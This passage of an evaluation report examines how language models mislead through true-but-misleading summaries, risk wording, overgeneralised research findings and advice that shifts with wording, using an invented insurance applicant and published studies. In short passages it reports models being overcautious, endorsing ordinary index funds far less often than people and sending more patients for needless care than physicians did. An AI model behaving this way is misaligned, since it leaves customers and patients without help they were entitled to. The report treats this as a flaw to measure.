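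A checker that only searches the accounts for "300,000" will approve the claim. The evaluator should instead record the company, measure, period, unit and value for each figure, and compare all five with the source. Text without figures can have the same problem. For example, Min and colleagues found a baseball player described as his league's "Pitcher of the Year" when he had been Pitcher of the Week.

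Sometimes a model has no source and guesses. An evaluator can measure this with a guessing rate. Of the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

An accuracy score hides such guessing. Suppose two models each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. One guesses on 60% of the remaining 300 and gives 180 wrong answers, while the other guesses on 5% and gives 15. The guessing rate can also mislead on its own. A model that is 95% accurate and guesses on 60% of the rest gives 30 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, fewer than the 45 from a model that is 70% accurate and guesses on 15%. And if the questions test only what a model knows, the rate doesn't show how often the model would invent something while summarizing a file.

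### True claims that mislead together

Even a text with high precision and high coverage can mislead, because both scores measure facts separately. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called MontageLie. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent toward Amy, and she later leaves him and goes out with John. A retelling that puts the outing first makes it look like the cause of the violence and shifts the blame to Amy.

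The benchmark uses 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and a model then wrote them up as a smooth story in the new order. Each story has four versions, from heavily to barely shuffled. Shuffling is measured as the share of all pairs of events that swapped order.

In the insurance case, even a small shuffle can mislead. The applicant has chest pain, gets normal test results, falls behind on payments, and then repays her debt. These four events form six pairs, and swapping the last two events reverses one pair. That is a shuffle of 1/6, or 0.17, just above the benchmark's most subtle level (0.05 to 0.15). The applicant now appears to have repaid her debt and then fallen behind, so she looks like someone who still owes money.

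Zheng and colleagues then measured how often each checker scored the true summary higher than a shuffled one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Checker | How often it preferred the true summary |
|---|---|
| FActScore, checking single claims | 50.5% |
| ROUGE (three versions) | 54.0–54.7% |
| AlignScore, checking single sentences | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 64.2% |
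| DoveScore, checking claims and their order | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than chance because it gave nearly everything a high score. DoveScore, the researchers' own method, multiplies the share of correct events by a score for their order. It did much better than FActScore but barely better than GPT-4o mini reading the whole text. On the most subtle versions, it did slightly worse than another model that read the whole text.

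The models in this test were small or are now old, so a current model reading the whole text would probably do much better. A stronger model wouldn't fix a method that checks each claim alone, unless the step that splits the text into claims also recorded the order of events as a claim, such as "she fell behind after repaying". The stories in this test also give events in a false order, which a checker could find, whereas the summary of the 46-year-old applicant contains no false order, cause or fact.

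Formal logic doesn't help with such a text. Some checkers translate claims into logical formulas and accept whatever follows from trusted facts. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that this lets misleading statements through. In its example, a sentence reports that John and Marilyn had a fight and broke up. The sentence is literally compatible with the facts even if John had decided to leave before the fight, but it misleads readers into thinking that the fight caused the breakup, because people usually mention two events together for a reason. An underwriter who reads about chest pain with no test results makes the same kind of assumption.

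A more promising approach is to compare what readers conclude. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) applies this idea to news previews that are factually correct but omit something that would change how a reader interprets the story. An insurer could give some underwriters the full file and others only the summary, then ask both groups whether the applicant shows signs of heart disease, whether she still owes money, and whether they would refer her. Those with the file should answer no to the first two questions and would probably process the application normally. If those with the summary suspect heart disease and refer her, the summary is misleading, even though every claim in it is true. The insurer needs several underwriters in each group because two people can disagree about the same file.

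## Judging how likelihood and risk are described

A risk statement can be true and still give its reader the wrong idea of the danger. To continue the invented case, suppose that 2 in 100 women of the applicant's age with normal blood pressure will have a heart attack in the next ten years, and that with her blood pressure the figure is 3 in 100. A language model could report this in several ways:

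| Wording | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Her risk is 50% higher" | (3 − 2) ÷ 2 | The risk was low to begin with |
| "One more person in 100 will have a heart attack" | 3 − 2 | That is half as many again |
| "97 in 100 will be unaffected" | 100 − 3 | It would otherwise be 98 |
| "Her risk is about 0.3% a year" | 3 ÷ 10 | The risk adds up over a long policy |

The first wording gives the relative change in risk, which is the increase as a share of the starting risk. The second gives the absolute change. "50% higher" would also be true if the risk rose from 0.002% to 0.003%, which is one extra heart attack per 100,000 people, or from 20% to 30%, which is ten extra per 100. Some readers may think a 2% risk that goes "up 50%" becomes 52%.

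The relative figure is useful to the person who sets the price of a policy. If the policy pays $50,000 after a heart attack, a 50% increase in risk raises the expected payout from $1,000 to $1,500. An applicant deciding how much to worry needs the absolute risk, which is 3 in 100.

The usual advice in risk communication is to give both absolute risks for the same number of people over a stated period, and to say how many people will be unaffected. The common denominator matters because "1 in 50" can look bigger than "1 in 33" to someone reading quickly. A good version would be: "Over ten years, about 3 in 100 women like her will have a heart attack and 97 will not. With normal blood pressure, 2 in 100 would."

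Experts also get descriptions of risk wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category reflects whether something can cause cancer, but many people thought it measured how much cancer processed meat causes.

### What readers take from words and numbers

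Models often describe risks in words such as "rare" or "likely", which mean different things to different people. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, compared how people, European Commission guidance on side effects and four chatbots interpret ten of them. These are five:

| Word | People's average | EU guidance | Chatbots' average (lowest and highest) |
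|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0.01–0.1% | 4% (2–6%) |
| Uncommon | 18% | 0.1–1% | 12% (10–15%) |
| Possible | 43% | – | 30% (14–56%) |
| Common | 59% | 1–10% | 36% (17–66%) |
| Likely | 72% | – | 69% (67–74%) |

If 5% of patients get a side effect, a leaflet that follows the guidance calls it "common", and the average reader expects it to happen to more than half of patients. This mismatch also complicates an example from this report's earlier list of errors, in which a model calls a side effect "rare" when one patient in ten gets it. On the EU scale, "rare" understates that risk at least a hundredfold, but the average person takes "rare" to mean 10%. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose meaning to use before marking such a word wrong, and for a letter to patients it should be the patients' meaning.

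The chatbots didn't always give a number when asked for one. When the question contained no special instructions, ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 94% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. Claude gave no number for 43% of anxiously worded questions, compared with about 19% of calm ones. These models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on newer ones.

Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, studied how people respond to such words. They told 200 people in the UK the chance that a lottery ticket would win 200 pence, then asked each person for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The chances were given as percentages to 51 people and as phrases from the reports of the UN's climate panel to the other 149, who later translated the phrases into numbers.

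The average translations were fairly close to the intended values, except at the bottom of the scale. People took "likely" to mean 69% on average, where the researchers intended 75%, but individual answers ranged from 25% to 100%. The researchers intended "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 1%, but the average answer was 10%. The highest answer, 95%, probably came from someone who wasn't paying attention, but even the median was 5%. This is a problem in insurance and medicine, where many important risks are small.

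The phrases also lowered people's asking prices. Among those who understood the phrase roughly as intended, "about as likely as not" lowered the price by 14 pence compared with "50%", and "likely" lowered it by 23 pence compared with "75%". Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid bets with unknown odds, and recommend precise numbers.

Their price result may not carry over to an insurance file. They found an effect for medium and high chances of winning money but no clear effect at low chances, and an underwriter mostly deals with low chances of a loss. The wide variation in the translations is a stronger argument for using numbers. A writer who wants to keep the word can put the number beside it. Bodenberger and Thommes cite earlier experiments in which adding a numerical range brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

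### Verbal calibration in nine models

Verbal calibration is how closely words such as "likely" match the probabilities they stand for. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested it in a setting familiar to banks and hospitals, where a statistical model makes a prediction and a language model puts it into words.

They simulated 100 predictions, combining ten levels of likelihood, from 5% to 95%, with ten levels of uncertainty. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and uncertainty is how unsure the prediction is. For example, a 5% risk estimated from 50 patients is less certain than one estimated from 950. For each prediction, they gave the language model 100 numbers scattered around the likelihood, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, with a wider scatter when the uncertainty was greater.

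The model then chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers presented the predictions in six contexts: floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights. They repeated everything ten times at each of ten temperature settings.

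Their calibration score measures whether stronger words go with higher values. Suppose a model calls a 5% prediction "very unlikely", predictions of 15% and 35% "unlikely", and predictions of 25% and 75% "likely". Eight pairs of predictions have different labels, and seven of them are in the right order, so the score is 7/8, or 0.875. The other pair is in the wrong order because the model called the 25% prediction "likely" and the 35% prediction "unlikely". A pair with equal values would count as half.

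A penalty for unused phrases then multiplies the result by log(phrases used) ÷ log(7). The model in the example used three phrases, so its final score is 0.875 × 0.565, or 0.49.

The nine models scored as follows. Consistency is how often a model chose the same phrase when it saw the same input again.

| Model | Likelihood calibration | Uncertainty calibration | Likelihood consistency | Uncertainty consistency |
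|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

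GPT-5.4 handled likelihood almost perfectly. Its score of 0.37 for uncertainty is harder to interpret because the penalty has a large effect. A model that used only two phrases could score no more than 0.36, even if it never put a pair in the wrong order, while one that chose among all seven at random would score about 0.5. The scores are low partly because all the models kept to a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were.

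The way the researchers measured uncertainty also lowered the scores. Their main measure works like the size of the sample behind a prediction, but how much the numbers vary also depends on the likelihood. With a sample size of 50 and a likelihood of 5%, the numbers typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points. With a sample size of 150 and a likelihood of 45%, they vary by about 4. A model that judged certainty by this variation would call the first prediction more certain, and the main scoring would count that as a mistake because the first sample is smaller.

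When the researchers scored against the variance (a measure of scatter), four models passed 0.40, which none had done before. GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B to 0.54, both still far below 0.96. This scoring seems fairer, since the models saw only the scattered numbers.

To test whether the models simply couldn't work out the statistics from 100 raw numbers, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues supplied the exact likelihood and sample size. No model improved on either task, so they conclude that the difficulty lies in choosing the words. This is convincing for likelihood, because a weak model given "0.25" could still choose the wrong description. It is less convincing for uncertainty, because no convention establishes whether a sample size of 450 makes a prediction "somewhat certain" or "highly certain", so the exact figure may not have helped the models much.

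The researchers also warn that some of the caution may be appropriate. A doctor wouldn't call a cancer prediction "completely certain", yet a model that avoids the phrase loses points. This can explain only part of the result, because a model that avoided both extreme phrases and used the other five correctly would score 0.83.

A model that called a 5% risk "likely" and a 15% risk "very likely" would put the risks in the right order but overstate both, so the researchers also compared the models' likelihood phrases with published numerical ranges. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and seven of the other eight models were off by 24 to 41. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood, which in underwriting would make applicants look riskier than they are.

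Most of these models are small, and OpenAI has released stronger ones since GPT-5.4, so the scores are a poor guide to today's best systems. An insurer can avoid much of the problem by using ordinary software to insert the number, and optionally the word describing it, from a fixed table. The language model then writes only the rest of the sentence.

### Research findings that become too broad

A model can overstate a risk or a benefit without using any probability word, by leaving out who was studied and for how long. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

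The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and looked for three changes: from a specified group to a whole category, from past to present tense, and from a description to a recommendation. Of the 100 medical abstracts they used, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. This table shows how many more of the summaries did:

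| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have prompted the models to produce them, but they haven't tested this. Adding "be accurate" to an insurer's instructions may therefore not help. Summaries that human experts wrote for a medical journal's digest were about as restrained as the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

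These figures don't measure the share of summaries that would mislead someone. Changing "coffee did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to "coffee does not increase" them counts as an overgeneralization, though many readers would see no difference. The researchers also didn't judge whether the broader claim was true. The dulaglutide summary matters more, because a doctor could act on the word "safe".

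Some evidence suggests that newer models still favor broad wording. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and two models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6% of people chose the bare claim "XYZ is an effective treatment", and 64% preferred "This study suggests that...". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim 52% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 usually agreed with the people. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek also rated bare claims as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. The study tested preferences and ratings, though, so it doesn't show how often these models overstate findings when they summarize.

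Sometimes the exaggeration is already in the source. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that models overestimated a treatment's benefit when the abstract put a favorable spin on the results, and that their simplified versions tended to keep the spin. Such a summary would pass a faithfulness check against the abstract, so the evaluator needs to compare it with the trial's numbers.

### Disclaimers

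Chatbots add general warnings to medical answers less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

The researchers counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. An answer that said only "I suggest you consult your physician" was recorded as having no disclaimer. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which put disclaimers on 81% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, so disclaimers on drug questions were already rare in 2022. The newest models in the study date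 from early 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

It's unclear whether the decline does much harm. In an experiment with 500 Americans, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared the usual one-line warning with a set of cards explaining specific risks. The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. But people who saw the cards were no more confident about when to use AI (3.85, compared with 3.97 for the one-line warning). The experiment didn't measure whether they made better decisions, so the loss of trust could be an improvement or put people off good advice.

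Readers can't use a disclaimer that appears on every answer to decide which answers to doubt. For the 46-year-old applicant, "AI can make mistakes" would be useless, while "this summary does not include the results of her heart tests" would prompt the underwriter to check her file. An evaluator should give credit for specific warnings like this one and very little for generic disclaimers.

### Investment risk

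Models also differ in how strongly they warn about the same investment. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, gave seven models twelve investment scenarios and scored their warnings from 0 to 5, where 5 was an unambiguous fraud warning. The average score was about 4.6 for fraudulent schemes and near zero for ordinary index and government bond funds.

The models disagreed about the products in between, such as a high-yield corporate bond fund and a property fund that uses borrowed money. Claude averaged 3.60 on these and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.93. Powdthavee considers Gemini's warnings too weak because they fell below the minimum of 3 he had set in advance. That is debatable, since such funds are risky but legal, and nobody has established how strong the warning should be. Still, two customers who ask different models about the same fund could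 get quite different ideas of how risky it is.

People who played the adviser recommended the fraudulent schemes 13% to 14% of the time, and the models never did. But the models endorsed the ordinary funds only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people. Excessive caution can harm customers here too, because someone who keeps all their retirement savings in cash may end up with too little. A warning score also doesn't measure whether the customer learned how often, or how much, such a fund loses.

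Part of the disagreement may come from the models' different default risk profiles. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama was cautious, Gemini was moderately risky and consistent, and GPT was moderately aggressive but variable. "A moderate level of risk" may therefore mean something different depending on the model, and a customer can't tell which meaning applies.

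*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of investment advice, fails any answer that promises guaranteed returns or calls an investment risk-free. Rules on balanced wording would usually forbid these claims anyway. A grader can easily spot "risk-free", but "has always recovered from past falls" is harder to judge because it may be true and still give the customer much the same impression.

### Checking what readers understood

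An evaluator can check risk framing by marking every risk statement in a text, noting what each one contains, and then asking readers what they took from it. Suppose a model writes this about the 46-year-old applicant: "Her high blood pressure increases her risk of a heart attack by 50%, so the insurer should consider excluding heart conditions." The evaluator records five things:

| What to note | In the sentence | What the underwriter needs |
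|---|---|---|
| Base rate (the starting risk) | Missing | 2 in 100 |
| Comparison | "50%", without saying compared with whom | 3 in 100, against 2 in 100 for similar women with normal blood pressure |
| Time span | Missing | Ten years |
| Hedge (any sign of doubt) | None on the risk | The figure is an average for a group, and her own heart tests were normal |
| Implied action | Exclude heart conditions | Whether a 3% risk justifies this under the insurer's rules |

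Ten underwriters then read the sentence, and ten others read a corrected version: "About 3 in 100 women like her will have a heart attack within ten years, compared with 2 in 100 with normal blood pressure. Her heart tests were normal." Each underwriter says what they would do, then answers: "Of 100 applicants like her, how many will have a heart attack in the next ten years?" The groups must be separate because anyone who had read the corrected version would already know the answer. The decision comes first because the question might make them think more carefully about the risk than usual.

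Suppose the first group answers 3, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 30, 50 and 50. The median is 15, five times the true figure, and only one person is right. If the insurer excludes heart conditions when the ten-year risk is above 10%, six of the ten underwriters would exclude them for a woman whose risk is 3%. In the second group, eight people answer 3, one answers 2 and one answers 5. The blood pressure figure in the original sentence was correct, so a fact-checker would have approved that sentence.

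The evaluator should report how many readers came close to the true figure as well as the median. If the true figure were 3, and half the readers answered 1 and half answered 5, the average would be right but every reader would be wrong. Readers can also copy a number from the text without understanding it, which is another reason to ask for the decision. Often there is no single true figure, so an actuary or a doctor should set an acceptable range before anyone sees the answers.

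The check should also cover sentences that give no probability, such as the original summary's mention of chest pain. The evaluator can ask underwriters what chance of a heart attack they inferred from it.

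## Testing whether advice changes when only the wording changes

A recommendation should depend on the facts of a case, not on how they are worded. Evaluators can test this with matched rewrites, which change the wording of a case but keep the relevant facts. The test needs no reference answers, so an insurer can run it on thousands of past files.

### Writing the rewrites

The evaluator first chooses a change that shouldn't matter, such as a synonym, a different order of pages, or bullet points in place of paragraphs. Each rewrite should make only one kind of change.

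Someone then writes the new versions. Language models often do the drafting because a large test needs so many, but a small slip can alter the case. These examples are invented:

| Original | Rewrite | Same facts? |
|---|---|---|
| "She receives treatment for high blood pressure" | "She receives treatment for hypertension" | Yes |
| "She went to an emergency department once with chest pain" | "She has gone to an emergency department with chest pain" | No, there could now be several visits |
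| "All the heart tests were normal" | "The heart tests showed nothing serious" | No, they could now have shown something minor |

Experts therefore check each pair before giving it to the model. One strict method is to have an underwriter list the facts in the original while a colleague lists the facts in the rewrite, and then compare the lists.

The evaluator next runs every version several times, each time in a new conversation with the same settings, and compares the recommendations.

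A model that referred every applicant to a senior underwriter would pass this test. The evaluator therefore also needs a reverse test, in which changing an important fact should change the recommendation. For example, if the heart tests in a file go from normal to abnormal, the recommendation should change from "accept" to "refer".

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the recommendation changes between matched rewrites. Suppose an insurer runs 100 files as they are, then runs them again with the loan history moved ahead of the medical notes:

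| | Rewrite: accept | Rewrite: refer |
|---|---|---|
| **Original: accept** | 52 | 8 |
| **Original: refer** | 7 | 33 |

Changing the order of the pages changed the result for 15 of the 100 applicants, a flip rate of (8 + 7)/100, or 15%. The number of referrals barely changed, with 40 in one version and 41 in the other. If the right answer for all 15 was "accept", the reordering turned eight right answers wrong and seven wrong answers right, so accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

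Some of the 15 recommendations that changed with the new order might have changed anyway. If running the identical file twice changes the recommendation in 4 cases out of 100, then about 11 of the 15 changes are due to the new order.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this background rate for a model that makes a series of decisions about a patient. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each, with identical text, and compared every pair of runs. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if nine runs recommend intensive care and one doesn't, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20%.

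On average, 8.7% of pairs of runs disagreed. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs, for which the model had no criteria. Across six models the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so an insurer can't rely on a figure measured on another system. Of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, 75 came out the same in all ten runs, and all the disagreement came from the other 21. A test set with many borderline files will therefore have a higher background rate of disagreement than one with few.

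Evaluators can lower the background rate by setting the temperature to zero or by taking the majority answer from several runs. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models the researchers ran locally stopped giving conflicting answers to the same prompt, but one they accessed over the internet still did so in 2.3% of pairs. Taking the majority answer from five runs cut the main model's rate by 39%.

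Bellibatlu and colleagues show that subtracting the background rate can also hide a large effect. Let *p* be the chance that the model refers a given file in its original wording, and *q* the chance after the rewrite. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the rewrite disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run of each disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which equals the average of the two background rates plus (*q* − *p*)².

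Because the gap between *p* and *q* is squared, a moderate effect almost disappears. For 100 borderline files with *p* = 40% and *q* = 60%, running identical text twice gives 48 flips on average, and comparing the original with the rewrite gives 52. That is only 4 more flips, even though the rewrite sends 20 more applicants to a senior underwriter.

The evaluator can catch this by counting flips in each direction. Of the 52 flips, about 36 go toward referral and 16 away from it, a clearly lopsided split. But direction isn't enough by itself either, because the 15 flips in the table split 8 to 7, and an evaluator who looked only for a lopsided split would find nothing wrong.

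### Getting every version right

Strict accuracy is the share of cases in which the model answers every version of the question correctly. Suppose an insurer writes five versions of each of 100 applicants' cases and the model gets 450 of the 500 answers right, for an average accuracy of 90%. If all 50 errors are on the same ten cases, strict accuracy is also 90%. If the errors are on 50 different cases, strict accuracy is 50%, and half the applicants could get a wrong answer because of how their case was worded.

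Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, applied this measure to 756 situations in law, medicine, finance and robotics, from which they made 54,756 questions. In one legal situation, a person wants to file a small claim against a national chain whose local store has closed. The benchmark asks whether this is a question about courts, in plain and negated forms:

| Form | Question | Right answer | Answer in the researchers' illustration |
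|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Is this a courts question?" | Yes | Yes |
| Negated | "This is not a courts question, correct?" | No | Yes |

The two answers contradict each other. Other versions name a wrong category, such as "consumer", or add a premise that points toward one.

On the yes-no questions, nine open models had average accuracies of 52% to 61%. Their strict accuracy was 0%, meaning no model got every version right for even one situation. On the multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 48% to 60% and strict accuracy was 1% to 35%.

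The zero is less surprising than it seems, because each situation had about 63 yes-no versions. A model that answered 95% of questions correctly, with errors scattered at random, would get all 63 right only 4% of the time. Strict accuracy is therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of versions. One doubtful reference answer is also enough to make a model fail a whole situation. In the small-claims example, the benchmark marks "consumer" as wrong, though its own definition of a consumer issue includes small claims about the quality of a service.

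The average scores are a bigger concern because they are little better than the 50% a model would get by always answering "yes". The models tested were small, with at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and had to answer immediately without reasoning, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current system would do.

The multiple-choice results isolate the effect of wording more clearly. The models scored 55% to 62% when the question was neutral, 70% to 90% when it suggested the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it suggested a wrong one. An underwriter who types "This one's a referral, right?" may make the model more likely to say it is.

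### Doctors and models reading the same rewrites

People are sensitive to wording too, so a fair test needs a human comparison. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,356 annotations from ten physicians and 226,191 responses from five models. The cases included posts from an online medical forum, messages from cancer patients and exam-style vignettes. For each case, the physicians and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. The reference answer was the majority answer of three physicians on the original text.

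GPT-4o rewrote the cases. A "colorful" version added words such as "really" and "very", and an "uncertain" version added words such as "maybe" and "I think". Other versions swapped or removed the patient's gender.

GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original text, slightly more often than individual physicians (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 points with colorful wording. The researchers changed the tone of only the forum posts and cancer messages, and GPT-4o scored about 90% on the original versions of those. Including the vignettes in the 91.7% therefore explains only a point or two of the drop.

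The researchers also made a tighter comparison. They kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite, and compared accuracy on exactly those cases. The figures are averages over all four kinds of rewrite:

| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
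| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 |

MedGemma's stability isn't much of a recommendation, because it was the least accurate model to begin with, at 74%.

The comparison also favors the physicians, because the researchers kept only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, which more or less guarantees that physicians will look consistent. For the tone rewrites, this meant dropping between 9% and 27% of the cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. If the researchers had instead kept the cases in which GPT-4o's answer stayed the same, the physicians would probably have looked less consistent. The table does show that some models often change their advice where physicians see no reason to.

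Gourabathina and colleagues divide the errors into harm, which resembles under-triage, and overburden, which resembles over-triage. Suppose 80 of 100 patients need to see a clinician, and a model tells 4 of them to stay home and 10 of the other 20 to come in. The harm rate is 5% (4 of the 80 who need a clinician), and the overburden rate is 50% (10 of the 20 who don't).

Most of the models had higher overburden than the physicians, and the rewrites often raised it further. Qwen2.5 was an exception. It was less likely than several other models to refuse home care, but it did much more harm under some rewrites.

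A few small wording changes can be enough to change a model's advice. In one case, a patient with stomach pain wrote about having eaten "something somewhat spicy". The uncertain version said "something possibly spicy" and had a few similar changes. The physicians recommended no tests for either version. All five models agreed with them on the original, but all five recommended tests for the uncertain version.

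An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), gave 800 versions of clinical cases to four older models and 36 medical students. The models again reacted more to tone and gender, while the students reacted more when a model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary. After these conversions, the students recommended more home care and fewer tests. The conversion may have lost some facts, since the simulated patient revealed only what the simulated doctor asked about. Either way, a hospital that tests only whether its summarization tool is stable could miss how the summaries affect the people who read them.

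### When tone carries information

One objection to these tests is that tone can be evidence. Someone who writes "my chest really hurts" may be in more pain than someone who writes "my chest hurts", and a doctor could reasonably act on the difference. The same objection applies to the reassuring remarks that shifted some of ChatGPT Health's advice, because a friend who has seen the patient may know something relevant.

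In one of the cancer cases, the rewording may have changed the medical meaning. The patient reported a week of pain and "difficulty swallowing", which the uncertain version changed to "some difficulty swallowing", a milder-sounding symptom. The physicians recommended a visit and tests for both versions. Four of the five models recommended both for the original but neither for the rewrite. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that two texts are medically equivalent. A physician might recommend a visit both times but worry less the second time.

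Still, the models' behavior is hard to explain as a sensible response to tone. Hedged wording led them to order tests for a stomachache after spicy food and to withdraw tests for a cancer patient who found swallowing painful. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

An evaluator can avoid most of the argument by starting with changes that carry no such information, such as swapping synonyms or reordering pages. For changes of tone, physicians should read both versions and say whether they would act differently or worry more about either patient. If they would, the pair isn't a matched rewrite. The objection is weaker in underwriting, where most of the file comes from doctors and lenders, and an applicant's nervous cover letter shouldn't affect the price.

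### Newer models

The models in these studies are small or old, but several 2026 studies have tested stronger ones. The largest effect is in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), for which Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Each scenario described the odds either as a gain, such as "60% chance of success", or as the matching loss, "40% chance of not succeeding". Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

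The answer changed in 32.4% of comparisons. The rate was 33% for GPT-5, 23% for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 63% for the older GPT-4o mini. Reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.63% of comparisons. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the text mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. Counting only reversals would have missed nearly all the changes, so an insurer should count moves between "accept" and "refer" as well as between "accept" and "decline".

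Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, found a much smaller effect. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and a patient's question in two forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged what each answer implied about the treatment. The two forms led to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. Most of the disagreement was therefore background variation, some of which may have come from the judging model. The negative wording barely affected measures of text similarity.

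Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used 50 medical dilemmas that often divided physicians, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. When they paraphrased the cases for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fewer than 9% of decisions changed. They couldn't distinguish this from the 3% that changed when they repeated the original wording. Reversing the values at stake did change the models' decisions, so the models weren't just giving the same answer regardless of the case.

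| Study | What changed | Answers that differed for identical text | Answers that differed between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (three of the seven models) | Odds of success or odds of failure | 7.1% | 34.3% |
| Yun and colleagues | Positive or negative question | 23.8% | 28.0% |
| Chandak and colleagues | Paraphrase | 3% | Under 9% |

The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but one explanation fits all three. A plain paraphrase leaves the emphasis unchanged, whereas describing the odds of failure shifts it to the bad outcome, which can matter most when the decision is close. The trial summaries in Yun's study often made the answer clear regardless of emphasis. *Framing Matters* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Across six model families, retelling a case in language that reflected particular values flipped 21 percentage points more decisions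 than paraphrasing did, while making the story more vivid flipped about the same number.

If that is right, when an insurer has one model summarize a file and another recommend a decision, a summary that dwells on chest pain could mislead both the second model and the underwriter.

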